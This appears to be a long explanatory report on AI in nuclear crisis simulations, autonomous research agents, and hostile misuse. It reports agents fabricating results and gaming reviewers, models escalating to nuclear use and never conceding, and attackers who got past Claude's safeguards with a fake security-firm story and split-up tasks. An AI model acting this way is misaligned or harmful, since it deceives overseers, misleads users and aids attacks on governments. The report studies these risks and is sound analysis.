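On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could bluff. The models had 30 possible actions, ranging from surrender through diplomacy and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, then saw each other's choice. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe than the model intended, and only the side responsible learned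 that it was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, a side threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. The table shows how the models differed. Its wins exclude games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins with no deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
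|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times in Payne's games, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, after accidents turned a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of battlefield strikes in the other into all-out war. Payne's main text attributes both outcomes to accidents, but some of his footnotes describe them as GPT-5.2's own choices.

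The deadline had its largest effect on GPT-5.2. In open-ended games it was cautious, lost every game against other models, and used nuclear weapons in only 17% of its appearances. With a deadline, it used them in every game. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

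Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's caution comes from training in which people rate a model's answers, since raters tend to reward peaceful ones. He adds that outsiders can't confirm this. Whatever the cause, an agency that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have concluded it was safe.

Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. When models de-escalated, they reduced the level of violence but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of all actions.

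Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and made bluffing more dangerous. A model that caused an accident sometimes tried to exploit it, reasoning that its opponent would now see it as reckless. The opponent had no reliable way to tell an accident from an attack. In a real crisis, the two sides might have a hotline or a trusted envoy, but using either also takes time.

### Do simulations predict real command?

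Payne's game rewards escalation. On each turn, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and a side that gains enough wins outright. Nuclear strikes wear down both sides' forces, but a side can use them and still win. A model that makes a concession while its opponent attacks loses territory under these rules, so the lack of concessions may be due as much to the scoring as to the models.

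The roles also encouraged escalation. Payne described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. Real leaders also have advisers, allies and families, and they know that deaths are permanent. Because the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. With 21 games, a few different results would change the percentages substantially.

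However, the rules allowed restraint, and the choice of model helped determine whether it lasted. In one scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, avoided several of these problems by asking models questions instead of running a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers cast different real countries as the decision-maker and sometimes added a sentence about a threat to the state's survival. They asked eight models each of the resulting 9,514 questions five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In escalation scenarios,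 a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their escalation answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation. A model's average answer can therefore look mild even if the model occasionally recommends extreme action.

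The gap between 1.9% of answers and 95% of games partly reflects the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across the two players. If each decision independently had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would still see it at least once. The rest of the gap must come from the different models, the scoring, and the way each side reacts to the other. Even a low rate per question can add up to a substantial risk if a staff consults the system dozens of times in a crisis.

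The answers also varied between runs, with all five agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions. Jensen and colleagues introduced some of this variation deliberately by shuffling the options and using a setting that adds randomness to a model's choice of words. A less random setting would produce more consistent answers, but consistent answers can still be unwise, and the consistency might hide from an officer how close the model came to recommending something else.

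Small changes in the question also affected the models' advice. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and for three models, the added sentences about survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate. Advice can reasonably differ between countries because their positions differ, but differences based on language are harder to justify. Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

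These simulations don't predict what a president or general would do. The closest comparison with people is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues of a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and their responses shifted when the scenario changed. The simulations are more useful as tests of an AI adviser. They give planning staff specific weaknesses to look for, such as advice that changes when a deadline appears. Staff can check for this easily by asking the same question several times, with and without the deadline, before relying on any of the answers.

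### Human control of nuclear weapons

No government in these debates proposes to let a language model launch nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, Britain, China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have each stated, in one way or another, that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other two nuclear-armed countries are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having such weapons.

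These commitments rule out letting a machine decide to launch by itself. They are easy to make, since few leaders want to give up that power. But a leader who keeps full control of the decision may still depend on software for the warning, the estimate of the enemy's intentions and the list of possible responses. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review tried to address part of this by promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Even under that promise, an AI system could write the assessment that a person then passes on.

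Attack warning is especially difficult because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system detects every attack and gives one false alarm every three years, and a real attack comes once a century. About 33 of every 34 alarms would be false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about three in four alarms would still be false. But officers would see a false alarm only every 30 years and might be far more inclined to believe it. A second warning system helps only if it fails for different reasons, and two sensors whose data pass through the same model can produce the same mistake.

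AI advice poses a less obvious risk. Military planners usually present a leader with several courses of action, and a leader with minutes to decide will probably choose one of them. If a model drafts the list, its biases shape the decision before anyone exercises control over it. Payne's models never used any of their eight options for conceding. A staff that relied on such a model could give the president several responses that all looked reasonable but did not include backing down.

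The Federation of American Scientists recommends that systems close to nuclear decisions have independent review, audit logs and tests of how people use the software. A planning staff could also require people to write down their options, including waiting and conceding, before they read the model's.

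## Can research done by AI agents be trusted?

A measurement exposes a wrong prediction only if someone interprets it correctly, and AI agents now often make the prediction and interpret the measurement. Their results are about as trustworthy as the checks that people or other software can apply to them. A computer can quickly check a formal proof, but chemists argued for more than two years about the identity of powders that an autonomous laboratory had made in 17 days.

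### How agents get science wrong

The crudest failure is for a language model that lacks a source or a number to make up a plausible one. If a subagent does this, the main agent may build on a result that nobody obtained. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. Made-up sources and results are fairly easy to catch because a checker can look up the source or rerun the code.

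Code that runs but tests the wrong thing is harder to spot because it produces no error message. One agent in the same experiment used a fixed list of words to measure how wordy a model's answers were. An automatic reviewer flagged that the list might pick up the topic of the answers instead. Rerunning the code would not show which one it measured, because it would give the same number every time.

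An agent can also run many analyses and report only the one that worked. Suppose a drug has no effect, and each way of analysing the trial (which patients to leave out, which symptom to count) has a 5% chance of showing one anyway. If the analyses are independent, trying 20 of them gives a 64% chance of at least one false success. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance is usually lower, but an agent can easily try hundreds. A reader who sees only the reported analysis can't tell how many others failed. A complete log of the attempts would help, as would requiring the agent to commit to an analysis plan before it sees the data.

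Finally, an agent may raise its score without answering the question. Oak Ridge's researchers guarded against this by scoring their code for correctness as well as speed, but few scientific questions can be scored so well. For example, an agent rewarded when an automatic reviewer accepts its papers could learn to write papers that pass review without answering the question.

### Testing a thousand hypotheses

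As with the search for enemy vehicles, even honest and competent testing produces many false positives when most hypotheses are wrong. Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true. The tests detect 80% of the 50 true hypotheses, or 40, but also pass 5% of the 950 false ones, or about 48, so 54% of the positive results are false. If only 1% of the hypotheses are true, 86% of the positive results are false.

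| True hypotheses per 1,000 | Correct positives | False positives | False share | False share after a second, independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% | 2% |
| 50 | 40 | 47.5 | 54% | 7% |
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 86% | 28% |

The last column shows the effect of repeating every positive test with the same error rates. Repetition discards a fifth of the remaining true discoveries but removes 95% of the false ones. As with nuclear warning systems, this works only if the second test can fail for different reasons than the first.

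Agents may also lower the share of tested hypotheses that are true. A chemist with time for ten experiments tests her ten best ideas, while an agent running 1,000 also has to test many that are much less promising.

Testing more hypotheses makes the results harder to check, even if the share of positive results that are false stays the same. Suppose a laboratory can check 100 positive results a year. If agents test 1,000 hypotheses and 5% are true, the laboratory can check all 88 or so positives. If they test 10,000, there are about 875 positives. After a year, 775 are still unchecked and about 420 of those are false, and other researchers may already be building on them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes this gap in materials science, where algorithms propose recipes faster than laboratories can try them. Milad Abolhasani,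 a researcher at North Carolina State University, suggests linking laboratories so that they learn from each other's results and repeat fewer experiments. That would save time, but it may also remove some of the repetition that catches errors.

### The A-Lab's new materials

The powders came from the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues announced in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made dozens of new compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), they claimed 41 successes in 58 attempts (71%), with the laboratory running 21 experiments a day.

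The A-Lab starts with a target compound that calculations predict to be stable. A model trained on published recipes generates up to five ways to make the target, and another model sets the temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them and take an X-ray pattern of the product. Software compares this pattern with those expected from known and predicted compounds. If the target makes up half of the product or less, the software identifies which reactions went wrong and generates another recipe.

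Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised doubts online about the X-ray analysis. He then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton on a full reanalysis. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes, and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

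The most common error concerned how atoms are arranged. When a crystal contains two kinds of metal atom, each kind may occupy its own fixed places, or the two may mix at random over the same places. The prediction database contained only the ordered versions, because random mixing is hard to calculate. The software could therefore classify a compound as new even if chemists had long known its mixed version. Leeman and colleagues found no evidence of the predicted order in 24 of the 36 compounds. Five were probably relatives of the pigment Naples yellow that chemists had described in the 1980s.

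In half of the 36 cases, the expected X-ray pattern also fitted the measured one too poorly to show much about what the sample contained. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and don't claim their own fits are definitive. But many of their objections, such as that a known compound fits the same pattern, don't depend on fine detail.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the compounds. He conceded that a person could analyse the samples better, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. That is a fair aim for an engineering test, but it doesn't support a claim of discovery.

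In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues formally corrected the paper. Their *Author Correction* explains that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, then reanalysed the other 40 claimed successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, which lowers the success rate to 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. They also changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

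The correction leaves part of the dispute open. Szymanski and colleagues don't say how many of the 36 compounds, if any, were new to science. In the corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, they also count a target as made even if the atoms in the product are partly mixed. Leeman and colleagues would call many such products known compounds. So the two sides could agree on what the laboratory made and still disagree about whether it had succeeded. The A-Lab can probably make many of the compounds it aims for, which is useful, but nobody has shown that it has discovered a new one.

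The original claim also still appears in a public archive, where a short summary above the corrected text credits the laboratory with 41 novel compounds. An agent that reads the literature could easily pick up that number. Investors remain interested in the approach. Ceder is now chief science officer of Radical AI, a company that says its own self-driving laboratory can make and analyse more than 25 alloys a day (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*).

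### Can agents answer open-ended questions?

The A-Lab had a fixed goal for each experiment. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do research in which they must also decide what would count as an answer. They took a central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave it to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents couldn't look up the human researchers' findings, which were not yet public.

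Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents discarded those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

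Criticism didn't help much. The agents sent their drafts to automatic reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but never started over with a better experiment, even though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, a tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

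Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to cherry-pick results. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant cherry-picking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data went against them, and one script could reproduce all of a paper's results. Both papers would probably have passed a screen for fraud.

A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, had similar weaknesses, although this agent found a suitable real-world dataset. The agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing.

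Two questions are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since. The graders were co-authors of the study, had already answered the questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. However, the researchers gave the agents an extra day and a chance to rewrite unreadable drafts, which should have helped the agents.

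Conference acceptance, the usual alternative test, is also weak evidence. A developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only those accepted. In two experiments, NeurIPS, the conference behind the six-point scale, sent the same submissions to two separate committees. The results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review process were repeated.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

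Mathematics should suit agents better, because a proof is either valid or not. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

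Many of the proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. But Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in one that affected the other two. It also revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but they are what OpenAI's own audit found first, so the true error rate is probably higher.

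When these reports appeared in October, outside mathematicians had not confirmed the major claims, and the advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed them. At a week per manuscript, checking all 722 would take one specialist about 14 years of full-time work, and some may take longer. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who found one of the papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. OpenAI promises clearer explanations in future. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (The Free Press Journal) reports that the company also keeps earlier versions public when it corrects a manuscript, which makes errors easier to trace.

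A valid proof may also not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who ran the website that listed the problems as "open", meant that he didn't know of a solution. The A-Lab's researchers had made a similar mistake when they treated a compound's absence from a database as a sign that it was new.

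OpenAI's claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, has also led to a dispute over credit. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

### Who found the enzyme system?

Anthropic faces a similar allegation in biology. On 23 September 2026 it announced that Claude had discovered an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20, and one agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. A similar pattern led scientists to CRISPR, the system behind today's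 gene-editing tools.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raises the possibility that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

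The dispute was unresolved in early October. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Dated records from his group could show who found the pattern first, but an outside auditor would have to examine the training data and the agents' logs to determine whether his chats influenced Claude.

The answer also affects how much the finding shows about what agents can do. If Claude found the pattern independently, its agents did in a day what a specialist group had considered worth years of study, and each group's work supports the other's. If it drew on Mestre's chats, the match doesn't confirm either group's work, and the agents deserve much less credit. In either case, nobody has yet shown what the system does or that it can edit genes, and Anthropic's work had not gone through peer review.

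### Which fields allow cheap checking?

Supporters of research agents can reply that human scientists also make mistakes, and that automation can make checking easier too. In some fields this is right. OpenAI says its model took 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Lean applies the same checks to the seven-hundredth manuscript as to the first, and it catches slips such as sign errors. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but that is usually much less work than checking every line of a proof.

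Replication can get easier too. Asharq Al-Awsat describes PoLARIS, a self-driving laboratory that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter. Such a laboratory could repeat its best recipe many times overnight. Brightness is easy to measure, so a second laboratory could test the claim without first identifying exactly which crystal it had made.

| Type of result | Cheapest useful check | What the check can miss |
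|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof assistant such as Lean | A formal statement that doesn't match the question |
| Faster program | Tests and timing on several machines | Errors that the tests don't cover |
| Brighter material | A second laboratory repeats the recipe | Whether the material lasts in use |
| New inorganic solid | A specialist compares X-ray and composition data with known compounds | Atomic arrangements that look alike under X-rays |
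| Function of a gene | Laboratory experiments, often over months | Effects that appear only in other organisms |
| Answer to an open-ended question | Experts judge the whole study | Whatever the experts also overlook |

Checking takes little work in the first three rows and much more after that. The difficulty can also vary within a single field. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach seems better suited to molecular compounds, where a change in composition alters the crystal structure in an obvious way. In an inorganic solid, some atoms can replace others while the X-ray pattern stays almost the same.

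Automatic reviewers might eventually reduce the resources needed for the last row of the table. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer was right never to accept a draft. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A proper test would mix strong and weak papers and measure how often the reviewer tells them apart. The Genesis Mission could run such a test on its own projects before it lets agents choose which results to pursue.

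### When errors reach the equipment

An error in a recipe can do physical harm once a robot carries it out. If an agent writes millilitres instead of microlitres, the robot will add a thousand times the intended amount of a chemical, which could ruin a sample or start a dangerous reaction. Autonomous laboratories now run around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*), so there may be nobody in the room when this happens.

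Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built AutoLabs, an agent system that turns a scientist's plain-language request into instructions for a laboratory robot. Before the robot receives a protocol, a language model checks it against a checklist that includes units, timing and transfers between sample plates. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the team tried 20 versions of the system, ten times each, on five experiments of increasing difficulty. The final version produced instructions that loaded successfully every time for the first four experiments and had occasional problems with the fifth.

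Successful loading means the equipment accepted the instructions, not that the chemistry was right. The physical robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments. When the system checked its own work without a list, it was better at catching wrong chemical amounts but sometimes added unnecessary steps, such as extra water. The check can be repeated until the system finds no more errors, but it may miss the same mistake each time, so the team keeps a human involved.

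A correct protocol can still fail when a robot carries it out. Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) points out that robots in most self-driving laboratories move without detecting or correcting errors in real time. If a gripper drops a vial, the robot may pour the next reagent onto the bench. The software may then record the recipe as a failure and steer later experiments away from a good material. The module adds a camera and a model that interprets its images, so the robot can detect the missing vial and adapt.

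Some safeguards don't depend on the agent. The A-Lab's researchers chose only targets that they predicted would not react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water. They also kept the machines on a separate network, with only the control computer connected to the internet. Other laboratories could set maximum temperatures and volumes in the equipment itself, where an agent's instructions can't override them.

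## How could hostile actors misuse or subvert these systems?

Hostile actors can use AI to attack a government, or they can turn the government's own AI against it. Spies and criminals already use AI agents to break into networks, and investigators have linked such agents to thefts from several governments. It is much less clear whether AI helps beginners make biological weapons. Attackers may be able to turn an agent against its owner without breaking in, because an agent that reads a stranger's message can mistake part of it for an order.

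### Espionage with AI agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) identifies the group as Chinese and state-sponsored. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

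The group told Claude that its members worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. It also divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The agents mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work.

People still made the main decisions, such as picking the targets, approving the move from exploring a network to breaking in, and having the final say on which data to take. But this oversight barely slowed the spies down. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed its findings for two to ten minutes. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could supervise 24 agents.

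Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including passwords that did not work. The group therefore had to check Claude's results, and Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But they are probably a smaller obstacle for a hacker than for a chemist or a targeting officer, because a hacker can quickly test a stolen password.

Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's records, and the company benefits when its product seems powerful, but other investigators have since reported similar cases. In *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI to steal Tajik government documents, researchers say* (Reuters, 11 November 2026), Satter reported that hackers had taken more than 2,000 documents related to national security from Tajikistan. They directed an agent built with Hermes, an open-source framework. The agent began exploring in mid-August, and the hackers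 got into the state's electronic document system about two weeks later. The agent then wrote its own program to download and organise the files.

The story rests on an account by CloudSEK, a security company in Singapore, which attributes the theft to a group that other researchers have tied to Kazakhstan. CloudSEK found that the hackers spoke Russian, worked Kazakh business hours and often connected through a home internet line in Kazakhstan. That is decent evidence of where they were, but it doesn't establish who employed them. Neither government immediately responded to Reuters.

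The security company Trend Micro describes how hackers, with help from an AI agent, broke into six Mexican government bodies in nine days around New Year 2026. Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026), in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, report an espionage operation in which nobody was watching the agent. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes a criminal whose agent, built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, scanned more than 460 targets and breached at least three.

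Investigators learned of all four operations because the attackers, or their agent, left files exposed on the internet. The public record therefore over-represents careless attackers. More careful groups may have had more success, and nobody can use these cases to estimate how many such groups there are.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more skilled group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole drone technology, and it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government. Its AI agents also monitored whether security products recognised its malicious software, and rewrote the software until the products no longer did. Defenders used to be able to slow attackers down by publishing a new way to detect their tools,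 but this delays them much less if agents can rebuild the tools overnight.

Technical skill also matters less than it did. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users stood out by how well they coordinated AI tools. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks more than the attackers' goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

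Attacks on governments seem to be increasing. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Recent targets included the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also lists the Canadian government and the European Commission as targets. Some of the rise could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

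### Tests on simulated networks

Real attacks provide little evidence of how often agents fail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, can measure failure rates on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack practice. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success on a range called The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* in December 2026.

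| Range | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version in 6 of 10 in May. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. |
| Cooling Tower | A network with industrial control equipment | The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. |
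| Zero Energy | A company network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. |

AISI spent five months building and securing the Zero Energy range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The models were told to take control of the research department's systems but were given no hints about how to do it. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

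Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to crack the range, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's figure of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra probably refers to its fastest run. At these prices an attacker can afford many failures. If only one in ten $168 attempts on real networks succeeded, each success would cost about $1,700 in model use.

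The range was easier than a well-run network in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse.
- Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no security team was watching or responding.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked recent security updates.
- A configuration mistake let the models skip part of the intended route.

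Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, cautions that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI nonetheless calls its findings a floor, since larger budgets and better software around the model would probably improve the results. Both can be right, because the models may be able to do more on this network than the test showed, but less on one that people are monitoring. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh also notes that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

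AISI also measures models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks, as METR does for software work. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth from roughly threefold to sixfold. The strongest models released since then have exceeded both trends, though the estimate for long tasks depends on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

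### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He named as his source General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

An anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies were running a test together. Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The difference is large, because finding a vulnerability is easier than using it to break into a system and reach its files.

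After The Economist quoted Warner, social media users claimed that AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that no outsider had broken in. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said the quote shouldn't be read literally and regretted not adding caveats. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

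Warner was relaying the claim second-hand while arguing for compulsory testing of new models, but he and Rudd are among the few people in a position to know. The NSA declined to comment, so the public doesn't know how many systems the test covered, what access the testers started with or how serious the flaws were. The testers' initial access matters because classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so an outside attacker would first have to find a way in. In both versions of the account, an AI model quickly found weaknesses in some highly secure systems.

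### Can AI help a beginner make a biological weapon?

For biology, the important measure is uplift, which is how much AI raises a person's chance of success compared with the tools they already had. The strongest direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for part of the work of producing a virus. Some could use language models, while the comparison group had only the internet.

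Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). There was no sign that AI helped beginners finish, but nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. By a rough calculation, the result is consistent with AI nearly doubling the underlying success rate.

The results on individual tasks look slightly better for the group with AI, which had a higher success rate in four of five. The researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty ranges from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may instead have made success less likely.

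The trial also doesn't cover everything an attacker would need to do. Its participants practised safe techniques, whereas an attacker would have to choose an agent, obtain it, produce it and spread it without being caught. AI might help more with planning than with manual skill. It might also help experts more than beginners, because experts know which questions to ask and can recognise bad answers.

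The models were from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. For newer models, the public must rely mostly on developers' own judgments about whether a model has crossed a threshold, the level of ability at which a company promises stronger protection. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

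This finding doesn't contradict the trial, because a well-funded team with trained biologists may gain a lot from a model that barely helps someone with no lab experience. But a company that decides whether its own model has crossed a risk threshold also bears the consequences if it has. Outside experts could check the company's judgment by repeating the trial with a current model and separate groups of trained and untrained participants.

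Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and had added stronger safeguards to its latest models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. Blocked requests are evidence that some people ask for dangerous help, but not that the help would have worked.

### Instructions hidden in documents

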